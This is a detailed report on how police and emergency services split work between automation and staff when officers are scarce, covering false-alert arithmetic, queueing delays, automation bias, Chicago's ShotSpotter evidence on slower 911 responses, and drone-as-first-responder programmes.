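# Dividing work between automation and people in public safety when trained officers are scarce

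## Why staff shortages change what automation does

Automation in public safety is the use of machines for work that police officers, emergency call-takers and security staff would otherwise do. Police forces, emergency call centres and security services have adopted it partly because they are short of trained people. Systems now in use include gunshot sensors, police drones, voice agents that answer calls, software that advises medical dispatchers, live facial recognition, traffic-offence cameras, gun detection in schools and automatic screening of airport baggage.

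Most of these systems keep a person in the process. The machine raises an alert, a report that something may need human attention, and a person accepts it, rejects it or goes to look. The arrangement is usually called a "human in the loop" when a person must approve what the machine proposes, or can stop it, before it takes effect. A staff shortage leaves fewer people with time to check alerts and fewer responders (the officers or paramedics who go to the scene) free to act on them. A system bought to save staff time can end up taking more of it. Whether it does depends largely on how rare the thing it looks for is, how often it errs and how busy staff already are, all of which a force can estimate before buying.

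### Where police are short of officers

In the United States the worst of the shortage seems to be over, though most of the largest forces have not regained the officers they lost. The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a research organisation whose members include the heads of police agencies, surveys those members about staffing every year. The 197 agencies that responded to PERF (2026) together employ more than 138,000 sworn officers. Their total staffing grew 1.4 percent during 2025, returning to its 2022 level but remaining below that of early 2020. A year earlier, PERF (2025) had found staffing 5.2 percent below its January 2020 level. Combining the two results gives a remaining gap of about 4 percent, but this is a rough estimate because the same agencies probably did not answer both surveys.

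Staffing has recovered better at smaller agencies than at large ones. Small and medium-sized respondents to PERF's survey have grown by at least 7.5 percent since 2022. *New FBI Data Shows Large Police Departments Are Growing Again*, by the crime analyst Jeff Asher, reports that 51 of the 86 departments serving cities of 250,000 or more grew in 2025. But the 15 departments that had the most officers in 2019 were still nearly 10 percent smaller in 2025, and Asher thinks many of the officers who left big cities moved to smaller ones and to county agencies. The national total, which doesn't show this difference, was 751,989 full-time officers in the FBI's *Officers Killed and Assaulted in the Line of Duty, 2025* (2026), about 2 percent more than in 2024, with a large gain in the South and a fall in the Midwest. Agencies report voluntarily, so some of that change may only reflect which ones reported.

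Some police departments remain far below full strength. Phoenix was more than 500 officers short in September 2026 (Buchanan, 2026, *The Phoenix Police Department is still more than 500 officers short*). Pittsburgh will have at best 788 officers by 2028, short of its full strength of 900, according to a city audit (Guza, 2026, *Pittsburgh police won’t be fully staffed at 900 for years, audit finds*).

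Police forces cope with shortages by having officers work longer hours and by dropping duties. Chiefs tell the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) that they rely heavily on overtime, and that many younger officers would rather have the time off. US agencies operate at roughly 91 percent of their authorised staffing on average, and two-thirds have cut back services such as traffic enforcement, according to the R Street Institute's *The Policy Agenda Sheriffs Are Ready For*. The shortage probably affects crime too. *Law Enforcement Officers* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites studies in which adding officers reduced crime.

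In England and Wales, by contrast, officer numbers fell only slightly, and almost entirely because of London. The Home Office's *Police workforce, England and Wales* (2026) counts 145,886 full-time-equivalent officers on 31 March 2026, 0.4 percent fewer than a year before. Thirty-four of the 43 territorial forces grew, while the Metropolitan Police lost 1,798 officers, about three times the net national fall. Specialist officer numbers have been falling for longer. Dedicated roads policing officers fell from 5,005 a decade ago to 3,765 in 2026, according to Police Professional's *Traffic officer numbers fall to lowest level in at least a decade* (2026).

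Headcounts are an imperfect guide to shortage. Even after its losses, the Metropolitan Police has 347 officers per 100,000 residents, the highest rate in England and Wales, while Lincolnshire has 152. The relevant measure for automation is how much work arrives for each person on duty, which no national body publishes in a comparable form. Experience also matters, because a person needs practised judgement to tell a correct alert from a wrong one, and a force can restore its numbers well before it restores that judgement. The Home Office finds that 29.4 percent of officers have less than five years' service, up from 14.4 percent in 2016, though it warns that forces record length of service inconsistently.

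### Four jobs a machine can take over

Saying that a force has "automated" a task doesn't specify which part of the work the machine now does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Designers can automate each function separately, to any degree from fully manual to fully automatic.

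In a school with a gun-detection system, a camera films a corridor (sensing) and software classifies an object in the picture as a gun (interpreting). Somebody chooses whether to lock the doors and call the police (deciding), and officers drive to the school (acting). The same product could hand over to a person after the second step, or it could lock the doors by itself.

Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and in public safety the change depends heavily on which of the four jobs the machine takes. Sensing and interpreting are easy to expand because any number of microphones can run without rest. Acting is much harder to automate, since somebody usually has to talk to a witness, make an arrest or treat a wound. Before automatic sensing, how many people noticed something and called limited the number of reports a force received.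 Sensors remove that limit without adding responders. Unless the alerts replace work that officers were already doing, they add to the workload of officers who are already scarce. Automation that settles a routine call without any officer reduces that workload.

### Why most alerts about rare things are false

How much work the alerts add depends first on the base rate, which is how common the target is among everything the system examines. An invented example shows how strong the effect is. Suppose a camera network records 10 million scenes, 100 of which contain a real gun. The software detects 95 percent of the guns and raises a false alert on 0.1 percent of the scenes without one.

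The software finds 95 of the 100 guns. It also raises false alerts on 0.1 percent of the 9,999,900 scenes without a gun, or about 10,000 scenes. The people at the desk therefore receive about 10,095 alerts, of which 95 are correct. They would see roughly 105 false alerts for every real gun, which is a precision (the share of alerts that are correct) of 0.94 percent.

Precision is low here mainly because guns are rare. If 10,000 of the 10 million scenes contained a gun, the same software at the same error rates would produce 9,500 correct alerts and about 9,990 false ones, for a precision of 49 percent. A buyer therefore cannot work out what share of alerts will be correct from a vendor's detection rate and error rate alone. The buyer also needs to know what share of scenes contain a gun where the system will run, and a trial with staged guns will usually overstate that share.

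This kind of software typically gives each scene a score and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. The operator can raise the threshold to reduce false alerts, but this also removes some correct ones. The table continues the example with invented error rates and an assumed review time of 30 seconds per alert.

| Threshold | Guns detected | Guns missed | False alerts | Precision | Time to review all alerts |
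|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| Medium | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 7.4% | 9 hours |
| High | 60 | 40 | 100 | 37.5% | 1 hour 20 minutes |

Moving from the low threshold to the medium one saves 75 hours of review but misses 15 more guns. Whether that is a good trade depends on what else the reviewers could do with the time. A force with few staff has more reason to accept it than a force with many, so two forces with identical software may sensibly use different settings. Managers are also more likely to hear about false alerts than misses, because every false alert annoys someone who may complain, while a force may learn of a miss only when the gun is fired.

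If the threshold stays low, reviewers may stop reading the alerts. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happened at Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University that gathers data on cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Its reviewers look through a stream of up to 5 million data points a day for values that could mean an outbreak or a reporting error. When the group set alerts for values that strayed too far from their recent average, it got tens of thousands of alerts a day, and the reviewers abandoned them and went back to inspecting the data by hand. They chose where to look by intuition, for example from what they had heard on the news, and missed important events, especially in smaller regions. Reviewers also could not tell whether uninteresting alerts meant a calm day or a badly set threshold.

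The team then replaced alerts with a list that put the most unusual data first, and reviewers could work down it for as long as it was worth the time. They recorded events 54 times faster than before. Joshi and colleagues present this as a gain over alert-based monitoring, but they compared the list with the manual inspection that reviewers had fallen back on. Only three data reviewers took part, and the people who built the system also evaluated it, so the factor of 54 is not a reliable guide to other settings. The finding that reviewers had gone back to manual inspection is more credible, since the paper cites similar complaints about other public-health systems, one of which produced 35,000 alerts a week. Ranking may also be of limited use in an emergency. A reviewer of hospital data can sort a day's anomalies at leisure, but somebody has to judge a possible gun in a school corridor at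 once, before the day's later alerts are available for comparison.

### What one more job does to the wait

Dismissing a false alert takes a reviewer half a minute, but if the alert sends an officer to an empty street, the trip may take most of an hour while other callers wait. How long they wait depends on load, the share of available staff time that work already fills.

The standard way to calculate this is the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang, who studied telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. Call centres still use it to set staffing. Let N be the number of officers on duty, T the average length of a job, and A the hours of work that arrive each hour, so that load is A/N. The probability P that a new call finds every officer busy is:

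P = B / (S + B)

where B = (Aᴺ / N!) × N / (N − A)

and S = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!

The mean wait, counting the calls that get an officer immediately, is P × T / (N − A).

Suppose ten officers receive eight calls an hour, and each call takes one officer an hour on average. A is then 8 and load is 80 percent. P is 0.41, and the mean wait is 0.41 × 60 / 2, or about 12 minutes. If a sensor adds one alert an hour, which also takes an officer an hour to handle, P rises to 0.67 and the mean wait to about 40 minutes. If the force instead loses one officer and has no sensor, the mean wait is about 39 minutes, so one extra alert an hour delays callers about as much as losing an officer.

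When the work grew by an eighth, the wait more than tripled because spare capacity, N − A, fell from two officers to one. The table shows the neighbouring cases.

| Officers | Hour-long jobs per hour | Load | Chance that all officers are busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 70% | 22% | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 8 | 80% | 41% | 12 minutes |
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 67% | 40 minutes |
| 9 | 7 | 78% | 38% | 12 minutes |
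| 9 | 8 | 89% | 65% | 39 minutes |
| 9 | 9 | 100% | – | Grows without limit |

A staff shortage increases both the benefit of software that removes work and the harm from software that adds it. With eight calls an hour, the mean wait is 12 minutes for a force of ten officers and 39 minutes for a force of nine. Software that takes over one hour-long job an hour shortens the wait by about 8 minutes for ten officers and by nearly 28 for nine, which brings the smaller force back to about what ten officers could manage without the software. This is the strongest argument for automation under shortage. But one extra alert every two hours raises the mean wait to 21 minutes for ten officers and to 98 for nine.

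No police force fully meets the formula's assumptions. The formula assumes that calls arrive at random and independently of each other, and that job lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which many jobs are short and a few are very long. It also assumes that officers take calls in order of arrival, whatever their priority, and that no caller gives up waiting. Finally, it assumes that every job needs one officer and that conditions stay steady long enough for the queue to settle.

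The most important omission is probably call priority. Dispatchers send officers to a stabbing before a noise complaint, so urgent callers wait less than the mean and everyone else waits longer. If a force treats sensor alerts as urgent, they also go ahead of routine calls, which matters in places such as Chicago, where gunshot sensors led to extra dispatches. Officers also adapt when calls pile up: they cut jobs short, skip patrols or borrow a car from the next district. The minutes in the table are therefore illustrations, not forecasts. The steep rise in waiting as load nears 100 percent is a more general property of queues and does not depend on the exact distributions.

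### The person who checks the machine

A force with too few officers to send to false alerts can have someone check each alert first. Checking takes far less time than a wasted trip, but it works only if the person can tell when the machine is wrong. Research on attention and on automation gives several reasons to doubt that people do this reliably.

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a person keeps watching for rare events. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites work by Mackworth from 1950 that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. This affects guards who watch camera feeds and, equally, operators who must notice when a normally dependable system has failed. Experiments on baggage screening suggest that rarity causes misses even apart from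 fatigue.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice even though they have information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them.

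The effect can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The system was a simulation and no patients were at risk, so the exact figures may not hold in a working clinic, let alone a police control room. Still, experience protected the readers only in part, and the least experienced did worst, which is a concern for forces in which nearly a third of officers are in their first five years.

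Staff shortages probably make automation bias worse. According to *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI that advises clinicians, the bias is strongest under time pressure and when the system has been accurate in the past. The framework also describes a tendency to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. Short-staffed control rooms are under a lot of time pressure, and making the system more accurate also weakens the human check on it, because reviewers learn to accept the output of a system that is nearly always right. But if reviewers see 105 false alerts for each real gun, they will learn to reject alerts and may reject the real one. Adjusting the alert threshold reduces one of these problems but worsens the other, and it is not clear that any setting avoids both.

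Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave that operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are mostly rare, abnormal and difficult cases, and the operator no longer gets the daily practice that would help with them. Skills decay without use, and people recall knowledge less efficiently when they seldom need it. An operator who takes over suddenly also does not know what has been going on. Bainbridge notes that manual operators in process plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to find out. The first generation to supervise an automated plant could rely on skills from its years of manual control, but later generations would not have those skills.

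Bainbridge was writing about chemical plants and flight decks, and some of the argument does not apply to dispatchers, whose work does not involve delicately timed manual control. Bainbridge also allowed that operators get plenty of practice where alarms are frequent, as they probably are in many police control rooms. The point about the mix of work does seem to apply. If a voice agent handles the simple calls, the calls that reach human call-takers are harder on average, and new call-takers no longer learn on the easy ones. Checking the automation also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

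Some evidence suggests that police leaders see the check weakening in practice. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) draws on a meeting that Microsoft hosted and helped pay for, with leaders and specialists from 13 agencies, mostly on the US West Coast. One participant described staff accepting tools' outputs without scrutiny, although nobody had decided to stop reviewing them. The institute argues that a human in the loop "is a design question, not a policy declaration", and that an agency has to decide where in the workflow the review happens, who answers for a wrong output and how reviewers record what they did. This testimony fits what the experiments would predict, but it comes from a small, self-selected group that discussed generative AI and related tools more than sensors.

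The same institute reports that 44 percent of the agencies at the meeting had given no staff any training specific to AI. (No whole number out of 13 agencies rounds to 44 percent, so the figure is probably a share of individual respondents.) Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, might require the greatest investment in training. Training takes officers off duty when a short-staffed force has few to spare. By the arithmetic above, if a shift of ten sends one officer on a course, callers wait 39 minutes instead of 12 until that officer returns.

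## Gunshot sensors in Chicago and slower answers to emergency calls

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that detects gunfire and reports its location to the police. More than 150 cities have bought it, largely to respond to shootings that nobody reports by phone. Chicago tried it in two small areas in 2012 and extended it to 12 of the city's 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. The city stopped using it in September 2024, when Mayor Brandon Johnson ended the contract with its maker, SoundThinking. Because districts received the sensors at different times, researchers can estimate how the extra alerts affected people who called 911.

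### From the microphone to the patrol car

The microphones sit on streetlights and buildings, about 20 per square mile. A bang reaches each one at a slightly different moment, and software uses the differences to calculate where the sound began. A machine-learning classifier then judges whether it resembles gunfire. If it does, the recording goes to a SoundThinking review centre, where an employee listens and either confirms a gunshot or rejects it. *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024), a federally funded evaluation of the system in Chicago and Kansas City, reports that the company promises to get from detection to the dispatcher in under 60 seconds on average, so the reviewer has only seconds to decide.

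*The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2024 draft) describes how Chicago handled a confirmed alert. The alert went to a Strategic Decision Support Center, a police room where staff also monitor street cameras and licence-plate readers. The centre notified the city's emergency communications office, where a dispatcher sent officers.

Chicago gave every gunshot sensor alert Priority 1, which left the dispatcher little to decide. Priority 1 requires immediate dispatch and also covers 911 calls about an imminent threat to life, bodily injury or major loss of property. Alerts therefore drew on the same rapid-response units and beat officers as those calls. On arrival, officers had to search a 25-metre radius for victims, witnesses and evidence.

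The company's reviewer is the main human check in this chain, and outsiders can't easily tell how good it is. SoundThinking has advertised 97 percent accuracy for 2019 to 2021, a figure that Topper and Ferrazares note nobody has independently tested. When an officer finds an empty street, the alert may have been false, or a real shooting may have left no trace. Misses are easier to count because a victim or a caller often reports them, whereas managers usually hear about false alerts and not about misses. Type Investigations (2024) found that the sensors routinely failed to detect shootings inside their coverage area.

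A perfect reviewer would save officers some wasted trips but would not solve the staffing problem, because a correct alert takes just as many officers off the street as a false one.

### Longer waits for other callers

Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, published in the *Journal of Human Resources* in July 2026, estimate how much longer other callers waited. They use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the average wait in a district rises by two minutes after it gets sensors, while the wait in districts without sensors rises by one minute over the same period. The method attributes the extra minute to the sensors. In simplified form, their equation for each call is:

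response time = β × S + district + date + hour of day + type of call + error

S is 1 if the call came from a district with working sensors on that date, and 0 otherwise. The middle terms account for lasting differences between districts, citywide changes from day to day, and differences between hours and kinds of call. β is the delay that came with the sensors.

The 2024 draft applies this to 3.6 million Priority 1 calls from 2016 to 2022. Once a district had sensors, finding an available officer took 64 seconds longer, a 23 percent increase over the average of 4.7 minutes. Officers arrived 103 seconds later, a 13 percent increase over the average of 12.9 minutes. The estimates are imprecise because there are only 22 districts to compare. The standard errors imply a range of roughly 20 to 108 seconds for the dispatch delay and 47 to 160 seconds for the arrival delay. The arrival delay was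 longer than the dispatch delay, which suggests that the available officers also had farther to drive.

Arrests also became less likely. About 2.5 percent of Priority 1 calls ended in an arrest, and the sensors lowered that share by 0.23 percentage points, or 9 percent. Officers also reported more often that they had found nobody at the scene, as would be expected if they arrived late. The draft attributes the fall in arrests to calls unrelated to guns and reports no change for gun-related calls. That distinction looks weak, because the estimated fall is nearly the same for both groups and there are too few gun-related calls to tell whether arrests fell among them.

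Delays also grew for Priority 2 calls, which are less urgent but where prompt action can still affect the outcome, and probably for routine calls. Police took 69 seconds longer to reach medical emergencies. Under Chicago's rules, ambulance crews wait for police if a scene may be dangerous, so this can delay treatment. The draft cites research linking each extra minute of ambulance response time to higher mortality, but few medical calls need police protection, so that research is weak evidence of how many patients the delay harmed.

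The main results changed little in peer review. The published abstract reports that dispatch was 22 percent slower, arrival 13 percent slower and arrests 9 percent less likely. These effects are for calls unrelated to gunfire, so they can't be the result of dispatchers merging gunfire calls with alerts. The more detailed figures here, including those on staffing, come from the draft and may differ slightly in the journal version.

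### Seventy trips a day

Once all 12 districts had sensors, Chicago sent officers to about 70 alerts a day, which doubled the number of gunfire reports needing a rapid response. Each investigation took 20 minutes on average after arrival, which would have added up to 23 officer-hours a day if one officer had gone to each alert. Records from 2019 to 2023 show an average of 3.35 officers per alert, so the draft estimates the total at about 75 officer-hours a day, not counting driving time.

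The number of alerts later grew. CBS News counted 29,829 from January to August 2024, or about 122 a day, so by the end officers were probably spending a combined total of well over 100 hours a day responding to them.

The 75 officer-hours that alerts used each day were still only about half of one percent of the roughly 15,000 available across the 12 districts, which averaged about 1,280 each. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) makes a similar point with counts of calls. Each month, Chicago police receive 30,000 to 50,000 Priority 1 calls, while in 2024 they received 2,000 to 3,000 alerts without an accompanying 911 call. Given that ratio, it is fair to doubt that alerts had a large effect on response times.

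Still, the daily average understates the pressure on officers, because many of those 15,000 hours belonged to officers who were not free to take calls. Alerts also came mostly in the evening and at night, and each tended to occupy several officers from the same neighbourhood at once. The queueing formula shows that this can lengthen waits considerably when officers are close to fully busy. The delays follow this pattern. From 3 p.m. to 11 p.m., officers arrived nearly three minutes later than they would have without sensors, while from 7 a.m. to 3 p.m., when alerts were few, the sensors had almost no effect on arrival times.

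Topper and Ferrazares also tested directly whether delays grew with the number of alerts. Among districts that already had sensors, each additional alert dispatch in a day was associated with an average increase of 6 seconds in the time to dispatch that day's Priority 1 calls and 8 seconds in the time to arrival. A district with sensors averaged six alert dispatches a day. At that rate, they would account for about 37 seconds of the 64-second dispatch delay and 48 seconds of the 103-second arrival delay, or roughly half of each. The rest may reflect other changes in those districts. The per-alert figures could also be too high, because days with a lot of gunfire are likely to be busy in other ways.

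### Delays on short-staffed days

If the sensors slowed responses to emergency calls by taking up officers' time, the delay should be larger when fewer officers are working. To test this, the draft splits each district's days at the district's median number of officer-hours and estimates the effect separately for the two groups.

| Days included | Added time to dispatch | Added time to arrival |
|---|---|---|
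| All days | 64 seconds (23%) | 103 seconds (13%) |
| Better-staffed days | 35 seconds (14%) | 60 seconds (8%) |
| Short-staffed days | 85 seconds (27%) | 138 seconds (17%) |

Callers already waited longer for a dispatch on short-staffed days, 5.4 minutes against 4.0, and the sensors added more than twice as many seconds to the wait on those days as on other days. This is what one would expect if scarce staff causes the delay, and it is the study's most useful result for a force deciding whether to use sensors. It is less certain than the main finding, though, because the margins of error for the two groups overlap. The evidence for a delay on both kinds of day is stronger than the evidence that the delay is longer on short-staffed days.

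The draft also estimates that Chicago would have needed 36 percent more officers to cancel out the arrival delay, but this estimate deserves little weight. It is based on one more officer in a district shortening arrival by only 1.78 seconds, which may be too low if commanders add officers when they expect trouble. A 36 percent increase also seems out of proportion to the half a percent of working time it would make up for.

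### Missing arrival times and other weaknesses

Arrival times are missing for about 45 percent of the calls because officers have to report their arrival and often don't. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting Follow up* (2026) similarly reports that officers recorded their arrival in only 49.3 percent of 6.5 million dispatched calls from 2017 to 2021.

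Missing arrival times would matter most if they were related to the sensors, and they may be. Once a district had sensors, arrival times were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be missing, mainly on short-staffed days. Topper and Ferrazares suggest that hurried officers don't report their arrival, which is plausible but unproven. If so, the true delay is larger than their estimate. The dispatch times are more reassuring because they are complete and show about the same slowdown whether or not the arrival time was missing. The 13 percent figure for arrival is therefore less reliable than the 22 or 23 percent for dispatch.

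The main results hold up when the researchers leave out 2020, leave out calls about gunfire, restore extreme values or drop any single district. They weaken only when the researchers remove the ten districts that never had sensors, which leaves the estimates positive but no longer statistically significant. In the draft, the researchers attribute this to losing about half the data. But those ten districts are also the only ones without sensors to compare with for the four and a half years after the rollout ended in May 2018. The result therefore depends on the assumption that, without sensors, response times in Chicago's most violent districts would have followed the same trend as in its calmer ones. Response times in the two groups showed no sign of diverging in the year before installation, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove that it held in the following years.

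Chicago also opened the support centres, on average about two and a half months before it installed the sensors in the same district. Controlling for the centres makes the estimated delay slightly larger, so they probably did not cause it, although the effects of two changes this close together are hard to separate.

Police workload has also grown in other cities with gunshot sensors, though not always with the same delays. In a Philadelphia experiment described by Piza and colleagues, Ratcliffe and colleagues put another company's sensors at 17 camera sites and compared them with 17 others. Police responses to gunshot reports rose by 259 percent near the sensors, with no significant rise in confirmed shootings. *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology* reports that gunshot-related calls for service in Detroit rose by 322 percent, but police travel times did not change significantly.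 Travel time excludes the wait for a free officer, which accounted for much of Chicago's delay.

### What the sensors did for shooting victims

The sensors do get police to gunfire sooner. In Kansas City, alerts came an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same incident (Piza 2024, *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City*). They also usually gave a better location. Piza and colleagues report that the alert and the caller's location were a median of 235 feet apart, and on the same stretch of street in only 47 percent of cases, so an officer who relied on the caller would often have started looking in the wrong place.

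The same evaluation tracked Chicago patrol cars by GPS. Officers stopped at the scene in 74 percent of responses to alerts and 61 percent of responses to 911 calls about shots fired, and they stopped slightly closer to the reported spot when responding to alerts. They also reached alerts 10 seconds faster, but this measure starts only when a car comes within 500 metres of the scene. It leaves out both the earlier alert and the wait for a free officer, so it cannot answer the question that Topper and Ferrazares ask. Police department figures reported by CBS News cover more of the response. In early 2024, officers took 11.9 minutes to reach an alert and 14.3 minutes to reach a gunfire incident known only from a 911 call.

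These gains can occur even while service slows for everyone else, because the sensors moved officers towards gunfire and away from other emergencies. Whether that was worthwhile depends on what the officers achieved once they reached the gunfire.

The sensors don't seem to have reduced gun violence. Piza and colleagues compared streets with sensors to similar streets elsewhere in the same city and found that shootings did not fall meaningfully and were no more likely to be solved. Police in Chicago were 45 percent more likely to recover a gun after a fatal shooting in the covered area, so the sensors did help police gather evidence. Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in gun arrests, solved gun crimes or the number of victims. Results from other cities vary more. Piza and colleagues cite research by Mares in Cincinnati, where gun assaults fell by 46 percent relative to a comparison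 area.

About 2.2 percent of alerts led to arrests between 2019 and 2022, which at 70 alerts a day is one or two arrests daily. The lower arrest rate on 911 calls in the same 12 districts meant roughly two fewer arrests a day. Both numbers are rough, but the city probably didn't gain arrests overall, especially since some of the people arrested after alerts would have been caught anyway through a 911 call.

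The strongest argument for the sensors is that they may save people who have already been shot. *Study: ShotSpotter may have saved 49 lives a year in Chicago* (Hecke, 2026) describes a working paper that six economists and other researchers released in November 2026. Using data on more than 41,000 shooting victims, they compared those shot on either side of the borders between districts with and without sensors. Victims on the side with sensors were less likely to die, a difference that would mean about 49 fewer deaths a year. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers calculate that a conventional test would need about 87 years of data. They argue that a city has to decide before then, and put the chance that the benefits exceeded the costs at between 70 and 99.6 percent. The higher figure assumes that the sensors did not cause more shootings.

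Weighing the contract's price against the value of the lives it might save is a reasonable way to decide under uncertainty, but the comparison should also count the harm from slower answers to other emergencies, which may include deaths. The contract cost $9 million a year, and the US government values preventing one death at $13.6 million, so preventing one death a year would justify the contract if its price were the only drawback.

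There is also reason to think 49 is too high. The sensors could save a victim by revealing a shooting that nobody reported, but only seven of the 143 victims whom police aided after alerts in the first eight months of 2024 had no matching 911 call, according to CBS News. Nearly all the benefit would therefore have to come from reaching victims a minute or two sooner, or finding them more easily. At that rate, police would aid about 215 victims a year after alerts, and 49 is almost a quarter of them. ShotSpotter never dispatched paramedics in Chicago, so any gain depended on police giving first aid, driving victims to hospital or making a scene safe sooner. In Camden, New Jersey, Goldenberg and colleagues found that sensors brought police and ambulances faster but made no significant difference to mortality among 627 shootings, as Piza and colleagues recount. It is still quite plausible that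 the sensors saved some lives each year, but a precise number isn't available.

### What happened when the sensors went off

If alerts delayed responses to other calls, ending the alerts should have made those responses faster. In May 2026 the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reported that police reached Priority 1 calls 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had lost their sensors, about twice the improvement elsewhere. Robert Vargas, the sociologist who leads the project, told WTTW News that ShotSpotter had clearly "wasted officers' time" (*CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides*, 2026). Mayor Johnson presented the analysis as proof that his policies worked.

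The 4.2-minute figure does not support that conclusion. The project compared the six months before the shutdown with the six months after it, roughly a spring and summer with sensors and an autumn and winter without them. City Journal pointed out that Priority 1 calls drop every winter, and that the drop is likely to help the most violent areas most, where the sensors were. The project also left out calls about gunshots, because police records did not always separate them from alerts. That makes sense for measuring the effect on other callers, but it means the analysis cannot show whether shooting victims waited longer.

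SoundThinking, which sells ShotSpotter and so has an interest in the result, made the seasonal objection more specific in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*. It subtracted the change in areas that never had sensors, which left a difference of 2.18 minutes, and then compared the two groups by month. In July and August 2024, with the sensors still on, their response times were already about equal. The areas that lost sensors did not have clearly faster responses until December, more than two months after the shutdown. Officers freed from alerts would have been available at once, so the timing fits winter better than the end of ShotSpotter.

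Comparing the same months of different years removes most of this problem. The Justice Project found that from the first nine months of 2024 to the first nine months of 2025, response times improved by 2.36 minutes in areas that had lost sensors and by 1.10 minutes in the others. The difference, about 76 seconds, is fairly close to the 103 seconds by which arrivals slowed when the sensors went in. SoundThinking had predicted that such a comparison would show almost no difference.

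This modestly supports Topper and Ferrazares. The project gives no margin of error, and the arrival times have the same gaps as before. Homicides fell by 32 percent in the areas that had lost sensors, during a national decline in murder, so officers there had less to do for reasons unrelated to ShotSpotter. Also, if every wait in the city fell by a tenth, the areas with the longest waits would show the largest improvement in minutes.

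Vargas was more careful before the City Council in June. He said police were responding about two and a half minutes faster, but added, "I'm not telling you that turning ShotSpotter off produced these numbers." He also told aldermen that the city cannot check the company's claims because the company owns the sensor data, according to WBBM Newsradio's *ShotSpotter study author breaks down data for City Council*. He was right not to claim that the shutoff caused the faster responses. The installation study has a longer record and a better comparison, so it remains the main evidence that sensors slow responses to other calls.

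### Whether an alert should rank with a 911 call

Chicago may soon have gunshot sensors again. Voters endorsed their return by a wide margin in a November 2026 referendum (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). Two weeks later, the City Council gave the city's procurement chief 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). WTTW News reported that the city has asked bidders for a system that covers all of Chicago and reports gunfire within 60 seconds with 95 percent accuracy. Citywide coverage would bring alerts to ten districts that never had them. From 2017 to 2019, those districts produced about 30 percent of the city's calls about shots fired, so the number of alerts could grow considerably.

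Whichever system it buys, the city could change how it ranks the alerts. Based on the combined 2024 figures, police answered roughly 16,000 to 24,000 alerts with no matching 911 call in eight months and aided seven victims as a result, or one for every 2,300 to 3,400 trips. Some of those trips also produced shell casings or other evidence. Even so, it is hard to justify giving such an alert the same priority as a call from someone reporting a battery in progress.

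A dispatcher doesn't know at first which alerts will have a matching call. If Kansas City is a guide, the call comes a minute and a half after the alert on average, and a dispatcher who waits for it loses most of the head start the sensors provide. A better rule might be to treat every alert as urgent when cars are available, and to put unconfirmed alerts behind life-threatening calls when they are not. Sending fewer officers would also help, since one per alert would have cut the daily total from 75 officer-hours to 23. But few commanders would want an officer to approach a possible shooting alone, and some cities now send a drone to look first.

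## Police drones sent before or instead of officers

A drone can reach an emergency while every officer nearby is busy with other calls. Some police forces now keep drones on rooftops and fly them straight to incoming calls, which is called "drone as first responder". Chula Vista, in southern California, started the first such programme in the United States in 2018. Unlike Chicago's gunshot sensors, which added trips for officers, drones can save officers trips, because the pilot sometimes sees that no officer is needed. In most programmes that publish a figure, this happens on about a fifth of flights. Almost nobody has measured how many of the avoided trips were in fact unnecessary.

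### From the call to the decision

CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a guide for police produced with the US National Institute of Justice, describes the usual steps in a drone response. Someone at a police operations centre listens to live 911 calls, often through an audio streaming service called Live911. That person checks that the address is in range, the weather is safe and force policy allows a drone for this kind of call. The drone takes off from a roof or from a charging box called a dock. A pilot watches the video, usually from a desk, and tells dispatchers and officers what is happening. The drone then flies back, and staff record the flight.

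Software can also start the flight. A gunshot detector or other sensor can launch a drone with very little human involvement. Police in Miami Beach are testing drones that fly to the location of an officer's body camera when the officer asks for backup. Most flights there are still manual because the streets are narrow and pilots work closely with officers.

The pilot usually decides whether officers still need to go. In Chula Vista, the pilot is a police officer with field experience who can phone the caller with questions before clearing the call, according to *Drone Cops*, Government Technology's analysis of the city's flight data. Pilots in Montgomery County, Maryland, can do the same. They base the decision on the 911 audio, the overhead view and whatever the caller adds.

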